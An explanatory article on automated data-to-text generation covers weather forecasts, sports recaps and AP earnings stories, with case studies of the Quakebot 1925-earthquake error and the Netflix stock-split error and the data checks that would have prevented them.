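# Automatic weather forecasts, sports reports and earnings stories: how text is generated from data and how reliable it is

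## What data-to-text generation is and where it has been used

Data-to-text generation automatically turns structured data, such as tables, measurements or match statistics, into readable text. A program reads a file of predicted wind speeds, a company's quarterly results or a box score (the table of statistics for a baseball game), for example, and writes the sentences that a forecaster or reporter would otherwise write. Weather services have published such text since the early 1990s. News agencies, newspapers and sports sites have since used it for match reports, earnings stories and earthquake bulletins.

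Gatt and Krahmer (2017), in *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation*, distinguish data-to-text generation by its input, which is not language, or not only language. Translation and summarisation programs also produce new text, but they start from existing text, so Gatt and Krahmer class them as text-to-text generation. *A Systematic Review of Data-to-Text NLG* (2024) (NLG is natural language generation, the wider field) lists table records, graphs, charts and databases as typical inputs. The distinction between the two kinds of generation is not always clear. ESPN, the American sports broadcaster, makes its automatic match recaps from event data, transcripts or both, so part of the input may already be language.

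The definition also separates data-to-text generation from the open-ended writing of a chatbot. If someone asks a chatbot why a team lost and supplies no data, the answer may rest on anything the underlying model learned in training, so there is no fixed record to check it against. Data-to-text generation always has such a record, and a claim like "won 20-14" can be checked against the table. The difference is in the task, though, not the software. A large language model, which is a system trained on very large amounts of text that can write when instructed in ordinary language, is doing data-to-text generation when it is given a table and asked only to describe it. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026) studies this use on weather and ice hockey records, among others.

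Error figures for AI writing in general are therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of an earnings story in which a program has inserted numbers from a data feed into a prewritten sentence. According to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2026), AI-generated articles are 8.2 times more likely than human-written news to contain hallucinated (unsupported) claims, but that figure covers AI-generated newspaper articles as a class.

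### From three wind readings to one sentence

*Exploiting a parallel TEXT*, by Sripada, Reiter and colleagues, uses an invented day of wind at sea to show how a program turns weather predictions into words. Three of the readings are enough to follow the steps.

| Time | Wind direction | Wind speed (knots) |
|---|---|---|
| 00:00 | South | 5 |
| 12:00 | South | 9 |
| 24:00 | South | 13 |

The finished statement, in the clipped style of a marine forecast, is "S less than 10 rising steadily 10-15 by midnight".

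First, a program or a person has to check that no reading is missing, that the times run in order, that the speeds are in knots and within reason, and that each direction is one of the sixteen compass points the weather model can output. Somebody also has to match each place to the right grid point, because weather models calculate values for points on a grid rather than for named places, and one point can stand for several oil fields.

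The next step is content selection, which means deciding which facts in the data the text will mention. The program that Sripada and colleagues describe looks for trends by fitting straight lines to the readings. Wind speeds of 5, 9 and 13 knots at equal intervals lie on one line, so the program drops the noon reading and keeps a wind of 5 knots at the start and 13 at the end, with an even rise in between.

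An expert forecaster, thinking aloud for the researchers while he wrote, described a different rule, which was to wait until the wind speed had changed by a significant amount. He put that amount at five knots. On the full invented series, with a reading every three hours, his rule picks the 15:00 reading, when the wind reaches 10 knots, and the statement becomes "S less than 10 rising steadily 8-13 by mid afternoon". A rig crew planning its evening might act differently on the two statements, although both come from the same nine readings.

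Word choice turns the selected numbers into phrases. The 13 knots become the band 10-15, the even increase becomes "rising steadily", and 24:00 becomes "by midnight". Sentence production then puts the phrases in order and applies the grammar of the marine forecast, which leaves out "wind" and "knots" and shortens "south" to "S". The simplest way to do this step is with a template, a prewritten sentence with slots for the direction, speeds and time. For the general public, the same content might read "Southerly winds below 10 knots will rise steadily to between 10 and 15 knots by midnight".

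Gatt and Krahmer divide the job more finely, into six tasks. The extra tasks matter when a text has several sentences, because the program must then decide how to order the facts, which facts to combine in one sentence, and when to replace "Walt Disney" with "the company". Their list starts with choosing which information to include and leaves out checking the data, which anyone building a system also has to do.

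Not every system takes the steps one at a time. In a rule-based system, people write explicit rules for choosing content, words and grammar, so an engineer can usually trace a bad sentence back to the rule that caused it. A learned system is trained on example texts and may go from data to finished sentence in one pass, which leaves no intermediate result to inspect.

### Deployments since the early 1990s

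Environment Canada, which runs the country's weather service, brought a program called FoG (Forecast Generator) into regular use in 1991-92. *Sublanguage Engineering in the FoG System* (Kittredge, Goldberg and colleagues, 1994) reports that it was by then producing 40 percent of Canada's operational marine forecasts, in English and French. In June 2003 another rule-based Canadian system, SCRIBE, took on all of the national weather service's marine forecasts, according to *SCRIBE marine* (Marcoux, Mclean and colleagues).

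The best-documented system of the next decade is SumTime-Mousam, a rule-based generator that a group at the University of Aberdeen built for oil company staff who support offshore work in the North Sea. The wind example above comes from that project. The group collected 1,045 human-written forecasts along with the weather model output the forecasters had worked from, looked for patterns in how numbers became words, and asked expert forecasters about doubtful cases. In an early comparison, the program's wind statements matched the human ones well in about 85 percent of cases, mainly on days with routine weather. Most of the other cases came from days with more complicated weather. *Lessons from Deploying NLG Technology for Marine Weather Forecast Text Generation* (Sripada, Reiter and colleagues, 2004) describes the system's first year in service at the forecasting company Weathernews (UK).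 It wrote 150 draft forecasts a day, which forecasters post-edited, or corrected, before they went to customers. The forecasters also used the drafts to help them understand and edit the weather data, which the builders had not planned.

Later weather systems were built to produce forecasts in large numbers. In December 2013 the Met Office, the UK's national weather service, put a text generator on its test website. It could write nearly 15,000 texts, covering three days for each of 5,000 places, in under a minute on an ordinary desktop computer. Sripada, Burnett and colleagues (2014) estimate in *A Case Study* that writing them by hand would take weeks. The Galician weather agency in north-west Spain published symbols and numbers online for each of 315 municipalities but only one written forecast for the whole region. In *Linguistic Descriptions for Automatic Generation of Textual Short-Term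 Weather Forecasts*, Ramos-Soto, Bugarín and colleagues (2014) describe a program they built to write a forecast for each municipality.

Sport followed around 2010. In 2009 students at Northwestern University near Chicago wrote StatsMonkey, a program that turned a baseball game's box score and play-by-play record into a story. Gordon (2009), one of the professors in charge, explains in *Machine-Generated News a Threat to Journalists?* that it found the plays that had most changed each team's chance of winning and picked a storyline to fit them, such as a comeback win or a pitchers' duel. In fantasy football, participants assemble imaginary teams of real players and score points from those players' statistics, so each match interests few people beyond those playing it. Automated Insights (2012), a company in North Carolina, announced that it would produce more than 50 million personal recaps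 and player notes for fantasy football in a single year.

Newsrooms came next, and their use of the technology drew attention in 2014. On 17 March, a magnitude 4.4 earthquake woke Ken Schwencke, a programmer and reporter at the *Los Angeles Times*, at 6:27 a.m. According to CJR's *How an algorithm helped the LAT scoop Monday's quake* (2014), the paper had a bulletin online three minutes later. Schwencke told Poynter (2014), a site that covers journalism, that he had begun work on Quakebot, the program behind the bulletin, after the 2011 earthquake in Japan, using alerts from the US Geological Survey.

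In July of that year the Associated Press (AP), the American news agency, began to automate its stories on company earnings, using software from Automated Insights and figures from Zacks Investment Research. AP staff had been writing about 300 of these stories a quarter, and Colford, in *A leap forward in quarterly earnings stories*, announced that automation would produce up to 4,400. AP reached a lower total, though still more than ten times the old one. White, in *Automated earnings stories multiply*, put it at over 3,000, and a later AP report covered by Nieman Lab put it at over 3,700.

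Automated coverage of high school sport has gone less smoothly. *The Washington Post* announced in 2017 that its in-house program, Heliograf, would cover every high school football game in the Washington area each week (Kennedy, *Gannett's failed attempt to cover school sports with AI raises eyebrows and questions*). The newspaper publisher Gannett tried Lede AI for similar reports and paused it in August 2023. The Washington Times (2023) blamed wording that put readers off, such as the description of a football game as one of the "close encounters of the athletic kind".

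Recaps written by language models began to reach the public soon afterwards. ESPN launched its own in September 2024 for women's soccer and professional lacrosse, with a human editor reviewing each one. In December 2025 Yahoo Sports began offering subscribers AI summaries of American football games before, during and after play (Pierce, 2025, *Yahoo is using AI to recap football games in real time*).

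Most of these programs wrote about small companies, villages and school matches that had no report at all, rather than taking over reports that people were already writing. Gatt and Krahmer give the example of football, where plenty of good journalists cover the Champions League final, but the statistics of minor games sit in a database where no reporter looks at them. When the generated story is the only one, readers have nothing to compare it with. Such stories are possible because they are cheap to produce, which leaves little money for an editor to read them before publication. AP's earnings stories eventually went out on the wire without anyone reviewing them first, although journalists still watched for errors and corrected them.

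### Three questions about reliability

The accuracy of a generated text depends on whether the data are correct, whether the text is faithful to the data, and whether readers take the meaning that the writer of the rules intended. A text can meet any two of these conditions and fail the third, and the remedies for the three kinds of failure have little in common.

The first possible source of error is the data. In the wind example, if a gale arrived and the wind at midnight blew at 35 knots instead of 13, "rising steadily 10-15 by midnight" would still be an exact account of what the weather model predicted. An auditor who compared the sentence with its input would find nothing wrong, and no change to the text generator would have helped the crew on the rig, because the error was in the forecast. One of the Met Office's own experts praised the machine-written texts and then added, "Looking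 back after the weekend, the forecasts proved to be correct too!" The credit for the correct forecasts belongs to the prediction data.

Match statistics and company accounts describe what has already happened, so a wrong figure in them is wrong from the start. A false statement that comes from wrong or misread input, rather than from the writing step, is a source error. A forecast can only prove wrong later, so its wording should show how uncertain it is. In the Met Office system, a text for the first day gives "temperatures of 6C", while one for the third day describes the highest temperatures as "expected during the afternoon in the region of 12C".

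A text is faithful if it states only what its input data support, directly or by simple reasoning, whether or not the data are right. For example, Wile's *This Is What A News Story Written By Robots Looks Like* reprints a sample AP story in which Walt Disney's quarterly profit rises 33 percent and beats analysts' expectations. Both claims follow from figures later in the story, which gives a profit of $1.84 billion, up from $1.38 billion, and earnings of $1.03 a share, against the 92 cents that analysts had forecast. If the program had added that a hit film drove the profit, that would have been an unsupported statement, often called a hallucination, even if it were true, because the earnings data include nothing about films.

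Faithfulness does not guarantee a good report either. Gordon describes a 2003 Chicago Cubs playoff game in which a fan reached for a foul ball that a fielder might otherwise have caught for an out. The incident became infamous, but it appears in neither the box score nor the play-by-play. A recap generated from those records could be faithful in every sentence and still miss what people remember about the game. No rule for selecting content could fix this, because the incident is not in the data. If a recap leaves out a decisive home run that is in the records, however, the omission is the generator's fault.

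Tests often cover only the step from data to text. An expert meteorologist assessed the Galician program's texts for accurate content and correct form. These assessments are useful, but they don't show whether it rained as predicted or how residents without training in meteorology understood the texts.

Reiter and Sripada (2002), in *Human Variation and Lexical Choice*, argue that different people probably attach slightly different meanings to the same word, and the Aberdeen forecasts support this. When the researchers matched time phrases with the weather data, "by evening" was the most common phrase for changes at both 18:00 and 21:00, though almost everybody took "by midnight" to mean 00:00. In *Choosing Words in Computer-Generated Weather Forecasts*, Reiter, Sripada and colleagues found that individual forecasters differed in the meanings they gave to particular words, so they gave SumTime-Mousam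 a single consistent set of rules for turning data into words. Arria, a company that sells text-generation software, warns in an account of the same research that a misunderstanding about a time phrase could lead to a plan to unload a supply boat at a rig at 21:00, the wrong time.

What a weather word means depends on the place as well as the person. When the Met Office team extended its system to the whole world, it found that "cool" means something different in the tropics than it does north of 45 degrees latitude. A program with one fixed threshold for the word could mislead readers in some regions even if it applied the threshold correctly.

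In early 2014, 35 people answered the Met Office's online questionnaire, and 34 of them said the generated text had helped them understand the forecast better. This is encouraging, but the group was small, its members chose to respond, and they reported only their impression of having understood. A stricter test would ask people what time they expect the wind to rise after reading the text, and compare their answers with the data.

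## Getting the input data right

A text generator works only from its input and its rules, so it writes a wrong figure into a sentence as smoothly as a right one. In July 2015 the Associated Press published an automated earnings story with the line "Netflix shares have decreased 71% since the beginning of the year", which Business Insider's *Humans* reprinted as an embarrassing mistake. A year later, the Associated Press' automated story *Netflix beats 2Q profit forecasts* included the line "Netflix shares have decreased 14 percent since the beginning of the year". The second line was right and the first was badly wrong, but they follow the same pattern, so readers could not have told from the writing which one was wrong.

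A business reporter, or anyone else who followed Netflix, would probably have questioned the reported 71% fall, because the company's shares were the best performing in the S&P 500 index that year. AP's software, Wordsmith, had no automatic warning for such a strange figure, according to Nieman Reports' *Automation in the Newsroom*.

The error from this one bad record also spread to other sites, because AP sells its stories to newspapers and websites. Splinter's *Did a robot reporter screw up the AP's Netflix earnings story?* reported that day that the *Los Angeles Times*, CNBC and other outlets had carried the story. AP corrected its text and most sites followed, but uncorrected copies stayed online.

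AP's managers blamed nearly all their remaining mistakes on data. Analysts at Zacks, which supplies the figures, compile the numbers AP has asked for from company filings, press releases and share prices, and they can mistype or transpose digits. Lou Ferrara, then an AP vice president, estimated that automation had cut the error rate in earnings stories from about 7 percent to about 1 percent, according to *Potentials*, a chapter of the Tow Center's 2016 guide to automated journalism. Philana Patterson, who oversaw corrections on AP's business desk, told Nieman Reports that the rate had fallen but declined to give exact figures.

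A research project had similar problems in 2016, when it published 21,928 automated posts about US election forecasts without checking each one. Columbia Journalism Review's *Computational Campaign Coverage* (2017) reports that the most common errors came from the source data, which a program copied from many websites. The data went wrong whenever a site was down or had changed its layout. The team never measured the error rate, and it found errors hard to trace because the fault could lie in the raw data, in the transfer between systems or in the writing rules.

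"The data were wrong" can be an accurate explanation and still a weak excuse. Whoever builds the generator decides what it will accept.

### The 1925 earthquake reported in 2017

Quakebot, the *Los Angeles Times* program, takes its facts from emails that the US Geological Survey (USGS) sends to subscribers. It copies the place, time and magnitude into a template and saves the result as a draft, which an editor can publish with one click.

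In June 2017 researchers at the California Institute of Technology were correcting the recorded location of an earthquake that had killed 13 people in Santa Barbara on 29 June 1925. The correction should have changed only an old database entry. USGS's *Errata for Latest Earthquakes* explains that the notification software instead changed the year to 2025 and emailed the event to subscribers at 4:49 p.m. on 21 June. The email reported a magnitude 6.8 earthquake about ten miles from Santa Barbara. By 4:52 the *Times* had posted a story on its website and a tweet about it, according to Anchorage Daily News' *A massive earthquake was reported in California on Wednesday* (2017). At 4:55 the paper added that the report was wrong. USGS announced the mistake on Twitter soon after the alert but did not email a correction until about an hour later.

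It is not entirely clear who, if anyone, reviewed the story before it appeared. The *Times* told iMediaEthics, a site that covers journalism ethics, that an editor reviews every Quakebot post before publication and that each post relies on USGS alone. This describes its usual practice but does not identify anyone who checked this post. The Anchorage paper reported that the story and the tweet went out automatically. The *Times* also called the tweet automated when it deleted it. If an editor did review the story, they had at most three minutes and missed that its date was eight years in the future.

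Other newsrooms received the same email, and most did nothing with it. The television station ABC7 in Los Angeles has a warning light for larger earthquakes and a seismograph that viewers can watch live, and neither had reacted. ABC7's *A 6.8 quake in Santa Barbara* adds that the email was dated 2025 but linked to a USGS page giving the year as 1925. *California earthquake alarm sounded* reports that few organisations responded because of the odd date. Claims Journal reported that nobody was posting about a quake, although millions of people would have felt a real one of that size. It also noted that the emails carry a warning that no seismologist has reviewed the information.

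Quakebot had failed in this way before. In May 2015, waves from two large, distant earthquakes, off Alaska and off Japan, reached sensors in northern California, and the automatic system there misidentified them as local earthquakes of roughly magnitude 5. Quakebot drafted stories on three of these false earthquakes, and all three went live despite human review. The Tow Center guide concludes that the editor trusted the algorithm. USGS seismologists deleted the false events quickly, but a fault in the distribution software kept the deletion messages from reaching subscribers, so a newsroom that relied on those messages would not have learned that the earthquakes were false.

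After the 2017 alert, USGS said it would change the software. Bob de Groot of USGS told iMediaEthics that the agency had added a step in which a person confirms such alerts.

### The Netflix shares that fell 71 percent

A stock split divides each share into several smaller ones without changing the total value of a holder's investment. Netflix (2015) announced on 23 June that it would give shareholders six extra shares for each one they held, and that trading at the new, lower price would begin on 15 July. It also published its second-quarter results on 15 July.

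AP's automated story that day was headlined "Netflix earnings miss Wall Street forecasts". It reported earnings of 6 cents a share against a forecast of 32 cents, and a 71 percent fall in the share price. The 71 percent figure didn't account for a seven-for-one stock split. Somebody who owned one share in January owned seven in July, each worth 0.29 of the old price, so the holding had roughly doubled in value (0.29 × 7 is about 2.03).

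The forecast has the same flaw, because analysts had made it for the old, larger shares and the company reported its earnings for the new ones. The table puts the figures on the same share basis. A story from the same day by AP technology writer Michael Liedtke (Liedtke, in *Correction*) gave the share price as $107.84 after a rise of $9.71 in late trading, which puts the regular close at $98.13. The January price is calculated from that close and the 71 percent.

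| | As the program compared them | Per new share |
|---|---|---|
| Share price in January | about $338 | about $48 |
| Share price on 15 July | $98 | $98 |
| Change | down 71 percent | up about 103 percent |
| Forecast earnings per share | 32 cents | about 4.6 cents |
| Reported earnings per share | 6 cents | 6 cents |
| Result | missed the forecast | beat the forecast |

Every number in the middle column was correct for either pre-split or post-split shares, but the program compared the two as if they were the same. That makes it harder to say whose mistake it was. Nieman Reports calls it a human error, because the analysts' data should have reflected the split, and Patterson said, "If the data's bad you get a bad story." The Tow Center guide blames the algorithm, which did not allow for a split. Both views are fair, because the split had been public for three weeks, long enough for Zacks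 to adjust its feed or for the people who wrote the rules to account for it.

Liedtke correctly reported the main point, that the stock had more than doubled that year, but his story needed a correction because he dated the split a week too early. An error like that does little harm, whereas the automated story gave investors the opposite of the truth.

### Checks that would have caught them

The simplest check is to reject any event dated in the future. This would have stopped the Santa Barbara story, which gave a future year by mistake, and even with the year ignored, 29 June was still eight days away. The software also needs an age limit, because if it had kept the true year, 1925, only an age limit would have held the story back. An hour seems reasonable, since USGS recorded automatic notices 3 minutes 40 seconds after one California earthquake and 11 minutes after one in Arkansas.

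Checking a date takes no noticeable time. When the check wrongly blocks a story, the cause is mostly a time zone mistake. USGS often gives times in UTC, the international standard, and a program that read them as California summer time would place every new earthquake seven hours in the future and block them all. Somebody would notice that on the first day. A date check would not have caught the phantom earthquakes of 2015, because their dates were right.

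Range limits, which reject impossible values such as a magnitude of 12 or a negative share price, are just as quick. In their usual form they would have missed both errors, because California can have a magnitude 6.8 earthquake and a share can lose 71 percent in half a year. They do catch misplaced decimal points and blank fields. The election project had filters that blocked a text when data were missing, and a similar filter would have stopped the school reports in which Lede AI's software left a placeholder where a team's mascot should have been. The drawback is that no story appears when a record is incomplete.

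A second source is a much stronger check if it is independent of the first. USGS counts tweets per minute that contain the word "earthquake". The Tow Center guide reports that the count was zero for the phantom earthquakes of 2015 and 56 for the real one off Japan, and that tweets can be used to locate an earthquake within 20 seconds to two minutes. USGS also maps reports from people who felt shaking, and the earthquake blog earthjay shows that this map was empty for one of the phantoms. Waiting for such confirmation would delay a story by a couple of minutes. It would also wrongly hold back some stories about real earthquakes at sea, in sparsely populated areas or in the middle of the night.

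The guide suggests that Quakebot could publish automatically once the number of tweets in an area passes a threshold. This looks risky because the 1925 alert set off dozens of automated tweets, and a program counting tweets after the alert would have included them. It would have to count only tweets sent before the alert, or only those from people who say they felt something.

Even checking the same source twice can help, because one agency's channels can disagree. In 2017 the USGS web page was right while the email was wrong, and opening the link would have taken seconds. In 2015 the phantom earthquakes also appeared on the web, so the program would have had to check again some minutes later. Deletions can also be wrong. In August 2011 an analyst accidentally deleted a real magnitude 3.5 earthquake near San Leandro, and subscribers received a message withdrawing it. The system then had no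 way to email them that the earthquake was real.

For company stories, the second source could be another supplier of forecasts. Liedtke's story used a survey by the data company FactSet, which forecast 4 cents a share. The difference between that and 32 cents is large enough to show an obvious error. The rule needs some tolerance, though, because two surveys rarely agree exactly. For example, 32 cents divided by seven is 4.6 cents, not 4. The publisher would also have to pay for a second feed.

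A flag for corporate actions, which are changes a company makes to its own shares, such as splits and mergers, deals with splits directly. Other parts of the financial industry already track these changes closely. OCC's *Netflix, Inc* (2015), a notice to options traders dated 29 June, gives the date of the split and the divisor of 7, and converts an option price of $70 into $10. A generator could check a list of such notices before comparing any two per-share figures, with no noticeable delay.

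The program can then either hold the story for a person to check or do the division itself. Holding is safer, and it affects only companies that have just split their shares. Automatic division goes wrong if the supplier has already adjusted the price. Dividing Netflix's January price a second time would have given about $7, and AP would have reported a rise of more than 1,300 percent.

A hold on extreme values would have stopped both that mistake and the original one. It is the only check here that doesn't require the builder to anticipate what might go wrong. The builder sets a limit, such as a 50 percent change in a share price or magnitude 5 for an earthquake, and a person must approve anything beyond it. Such a rule would have caught the Netflix story, the 1925 earthquake and at least two of the phantoms.

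Having a person check extreme cases before publication has the biggest drawbacks of all the safeguards, because those are the cases people most want to read about quickly. For earthquakes, the delay depends on how long a seismologist needs. USGS and its partners usually cancelled false events within 4 to 15 minutes, and confirming the San Leandro earthquake took about 21 minutes, whereas Quakebot became known for publishing within three. For earnings, if 1% of AP's roughly 3,500 stories a quarter crossed the limit for review, an editor would have to check 35, most of them within a few busy weeks and many about unfamiliar small companies.

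The Pacific Northwest Seismic Network's *Why earthquakes disappear* describes a filter that successfully held back false earthquake reports. The network covers Washington and Oregon, and its system releases an automatic result only if the uncertainty in the calculation is small. It marks the others "DUBIOUS" and pages a seismologist. During the two nights in May 2015 when California issued its false reports, the filter held back eight or so false earthquakes with magnitudes up to 5.3 and let through a small one that turned out to be real. The system woke a seismologist twice. However, USGS reports that, in its experience, stricter standards also block genuine earthquakes.

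Holding a story for review prevents an error only if the reviewer catches it. In 2015, a person at the *Times* already had to approve Quakebot's stories, and three false ones were still published. Editors have little reason to doubt a tidy draft, but a warning such as "dated eight days from now" or "price down 71 percent, split this week" shows them what to check.

### The Nevada alert of December 2025

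Some alerts are too urgent to wait for such checks. On 4 December 2025, phones across northern California and Nevada received a warning of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. According to preliminary findings in USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), ShakeAlert, the early warning system on the US west coast, had combined false readings from five stations. Three resulted from faulty communications with Reno, one came from a broken seismometer, and one was ordinary city noise. ShakeAlert has safeguards against such signals, but USGS acknowledges that they "proved insufficient in this case".

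De Groot told KQED, in *False Earthquake Alert Likely Triggered by 'Something Out in the Field'*, that the alert was the first wholly false one the system had delivered. The system had issued more than 170 real alerts since 2019. At least one television station, KTVU, reported the supposed earthquake as news.

The local site Sierra Daily News also reported the earthquake. Its article, *Magnitude 5.9 Earthquake Strikes Near Carson City Nevada Causing Strong Shaking* (2025), stated that "dangerous ground shaking occurred" and that people in Reno, 26 miles away, should have felt light shaking. Whether or not a program wrote the article, its claims follow from the data. Anyone with a magnitude, a depth and a map can work out who should have felt the shock, and the result reads like an account of something that took place.

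A date rule or a range limit would not have helped, because the time was right and the magnitude was plausible. A real earthquake of magnitude 5.7 had struck 39 miles east of Carson City a year earlier. The first message about that earthquake went out 16 seconds after it began and gave exactly the right magnitude (ShakeAlert, 2024). Holding back large values from the region would have delayed that correct warning.

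Even a very short wait can matter. Reuters' *Chinese research institute apologises after sparking alarm with 7.7 quake alert* (2026) describes a private warning network's alert for a magnitude 4.7 earthquake in China's Sichuan province in August 2026. The network announced a magnitude of 7.7 after five seconds, then lowered it to 6.4 at the sixth second and 3.7 at the seventh. Waiting two more seconds would have avoided the panic, but in a real magnitude 7.7 earthquake, that delay could leave people less time to get under a table.

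A program that writes news stories about earthquakes can wait for a second source, even when its data comes from a warning system that can't. An article published three minutes after the quake is too late to help anyone take cover.

### Results sent in by coaches and the public

Earthquake and share data at least come from organisations whose job is to get them right, but small sports events often have no such organisation. In March 2015 AP announced that it would automate stories about lower-division college games, using statistics from the NCAA, which runs most American college sport. According to Tow Center's *Limitations*, another chapter of the same guide, the work proved harder than AP had expected. The data were messy and contained errors because coaches often entered them without strict checks.

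Data on school matches is usually less reliable. The score may come from a coach, a parent or a spectator with a phone, and there may be no official record to compare it with. Publishers can still check that the points in each quarter add up to the final score, that the players' points add up to the team's, and that the match is on the fixture list for that day.

Checking that the quarter scores add up to the final score does not catch every error. If a spectator reports a 20-14 win for the wrong team and swaps the quarter scores too, the totals are correct but the story names the wrong winner. A half-time score sent in as the final score also passes if the sender leaves the later quarters blank and the program treats blanks as zeros. Only someone else who was at the game can catch these errors, ideally someone from the other team's side, since two parents who copied the same wrong post count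 as one source.

Waiting for two matching reports of a score can take hours, and for a match with thirty spectators the second may never come. The publisher must then either drop the story or rely on one person's report. If that report is wrong, the error will probably go uncorrected until a player's family complains. A publisher that runs the story can at least tell readers who supplied the score.

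## Deciding what to report

A text generator must leave out most of its data, even data that have passed every check. In one neonatal intensive care unit, sensors took seven measurements of a baby every second, or nearly 19,000 in 45 minutes, but the staff had time to read only a few paragraphs. Choosing which readings to mention is called content selection. Mistakes at this step are hard to spot because every sentence in the finished text can still be true.

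### Straight lines through a wind forecast

SumTime-Mousam, the Aberdeen program for marine forecasts, selects content by segmentation. It replaces a series of readings with a few straight lines and reports only the points where the lines begin and end. Sripada and colleagues borrowed the method from data mining, where it starts with a short line between each pair of neighbouring readings. It then repeatedly merges the two adjoining lines that one longer line can replace with the least error, and stops when any further merger would push the error past a limit the builder set.

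The table applies a simple version of the method to a real prediction for 25 October 2000 at three oil fields east of Shetland. The error is the largest gap, in knots, between a reading and the line that replaces it.

| Time | 00:00 | 03:00 | 06:00 | 09:00 | 12:00 | 15:00 | 18:00 | 21:00 | 24:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted speed (knots) | 12 | 11 | 18 | 16 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 20 | 26 |
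| Kept with a limit of 4 knots | 12 | | 18 | | | 15 | | | 26 |
| Kept with a limit of 5 knots | 12 | | | | | 15 | | | 26 |
| Kept with a limit of 6 knots | 12 | | | | | | | | 26 |

The 09:00 reading is one of the first the method removes, because a line from 18 knots at 06:00 to 15 knots at 12:00 passes through 16.5 at 09:00, only half a knot from the prediction. With a limit of 4 knots, the method produces three lines, and the forecast has the wind rising to 18 knots by early morning, easing to 15 by mid afternoon and reaching 26 by midnight.

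With a limit of 5 knots, the early morning rise disappears. One line runs from 12 knots at 00:00 to 15 in mid-afternoon. At 06:00 it passes through 13.2 knots, 4.8 below the prediction and just inside the limit. A crew planning to unload a supply boat at six in the morning would expect about 13 knots and meet 18, although every number in the forecast would match the data. With a limit of 6 knots, a single line covers the whole day, and a reader would expect almost 21 knots at 15:00, when the model predicted 15.

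The human forecaster who wrote up that day kept the morning rise, giving 16-20 knots "in the morning" and 24-28 late in the evening, and left out the slight easing in between. A rule with thresholds would have picked the same speeds. Reiter, Sripada and Robertson (2003), in *Acquiring Correct Knowledge for Natural Language Generation*, describe such a rule, which one of the project's meteorologists put in a spreadsheet. Under this rule, a forecast mentioned a change of 5 knots or more if the wind ended up between 15 and 40 knots, and otherwise only a change of 10 knots or more. Moderate changes matter mainly in that range because light winds hardly affect the unloading of a boat, and nobody tries to unload one in very heavy winds.

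Across the whole collection of forecasts, though, segmentation matched the human choices better than the expert's thresholds did. The meteorologist came to agree. He had used the size of the change partly because it is easy to understand for people who aren't programmers or data analysts. Reiter and colleagues still thought he was probably right that the threshold should depend on what the reader will do with the forecast, and that builders should set it in consultation with the customer.

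Plain segmentation with one limit goes against that advice, since it treats a 5-knot error in a light wind like a 5-knot error in a strong one. Sripada, Reiter and colleagues (2002) point out in *Segmenting Time Series for Weather Forecasting* that data miners designed segmentation for analysing data, so anyone who uses it to inform readers has to adapt it. *Textual Summarization of Time Series using CBR* (case-based reasoning) instead describes a program that looks up similar past days and copies the number of lines from them. The builder doesn't have to pick a limit, but the program will leave out whatever the earlier forecasters tended to leave out.

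### Ranking plays and choosing an angle

The record of a baseball game is a list of plays, with no trend to fit a line to, so StatsMonkey, the Northwestern students' program, ranked the plays by how much each one changed a team's chance of winning.

The *Game Strategy Explorer* on Baseball Savant, Major League Baseball's statistics site, shows how analysts calculate a team's chance of winning. They take the score, the inning, the number of outs and the positions of the runners, and count how often teams in the same situation went on to win. Home teams that lead by four runs in the seventh inning, with two outs and a runner on third, have won 97 percent of the time. If such a team lost, its chance would fall by 97 percentage points over the rest of the game, and a program could rank the later plays by how much each one changed it. Even a long home run by a team already leading by nine runs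 would rank near the bottom, because it would barely change the chance of winning.

According to Baseball Savant, the calculation ignores who is playing. A rookie's first hit counts the same as a veteran's last if both come in the same situation.

The ranking picks out a few important plays, but the program still needs a narrative to connect them. According to Northwestern University's *Sportswriting Is Monkey Business*, StatsMonkey chose one or more narrative arcs, which its makers call angles, to fit the numbers. The patent application *System and method for using data and angles* (Allen, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that tests each angle's conditions against the data, then filters the angles that pass.

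If a team trails 1-0 until the last inning and then scores twice to win 2-1, the game probably meets the conditions for both a comeback and a pitchers' duel, in which both teams' pitchers allow very few runs. A comeback story would open with the final hits, while a pitchers' duel story would open with the strikeouts and might have the losing pitcher as its hero. Both stories could be faithful to the data but give readers rather different ideas of the game.

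Kris Hammond and Larry Birnbaum, two professors who had supervised the project, turned the idea into a company, Narrative Science. It hired out its software to write about baseball at every level, including youth games that parents and coaches scored on a phone app. BaseballHQ's *It was a dark and stormy night* reports that experienced journalists helped the company to find angles, among them the margin of victory, a comeback, a star's performance and significant or unusual statistics. Finding such statistics takes more than the record of one game, since a program can recognise fifteen strikeouts as a school record only if it also holds the school's earlier results.

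Ranking plays individually also misses runs of them. Sports writers often combine several events into one remark, such as that a team kicked four goals in a row. Lareau, Dras and Dale (2011), who were building a generator for Australian football, found that machine-learned selection tended to pick out separate items, while handmade rules took a lot of work to adapt to a new subject. They developed a simple technique that automatically finds sequences worth reporting.

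### The BT-45 trial

In weather and sport, researchers have mostly judged a program's choice of what to report by comparing it with what human writers chose. The BabyTalk project at Aberdeen instead tested how readers used the summaries to make decisions. Its program, BT-45, summarised about 45 minutes of data on a baby in intensive care, including heart rate, blood oxygen, temperature and events such as a blood transfusion. *The Importance of Narrative and Other Lessons from an Evaluation* (Reiter, Gatt and colleagues, 2008) reports how 35 doctors and nurses used the summaries to choose treatments.

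The project's medical partners picked 24 stretches of data and wrote a summary of each by hand, without explicit medical interpretation. The team added a BT-45 summary and a set of graphs for each. Every participant saw eight cases in each of the three forms, along with some background on the baby, and had three minutes per case to tick actions on a list of 18. The medical partners had marked beforehand which actions were appropriate, inappropriate or neutral.

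Each participant's score was the share of appropriate actions they ticked minus the share of inappropriate ones. In one case, which had 4 appropriate actions and 12 inappropriate ones, a nurse who ticked two appropriate actions and an unnecessary X-ray would score 0.50 minus 0.08, or 0.42.

The human texts had the highest mean score, 0.39. BT-45 scored 0.34 and the graphs 0.33, with no significant difference between them. Matching the graphs was respectable for a program. The human texts were also hardly a practical alternative, because some summaries of this kind had taken several hours to write in an earlier experiment. The gap between human and computer text varied with what the baby or the equipment needed.

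| Main action needed | Human text | BT-45 |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust monitoring equipment | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| Manage temperature | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| No action | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Adjust CPAP (air pressure that helps the baby breathe) | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Adjust ventilation | 0.22 | 0.23 |
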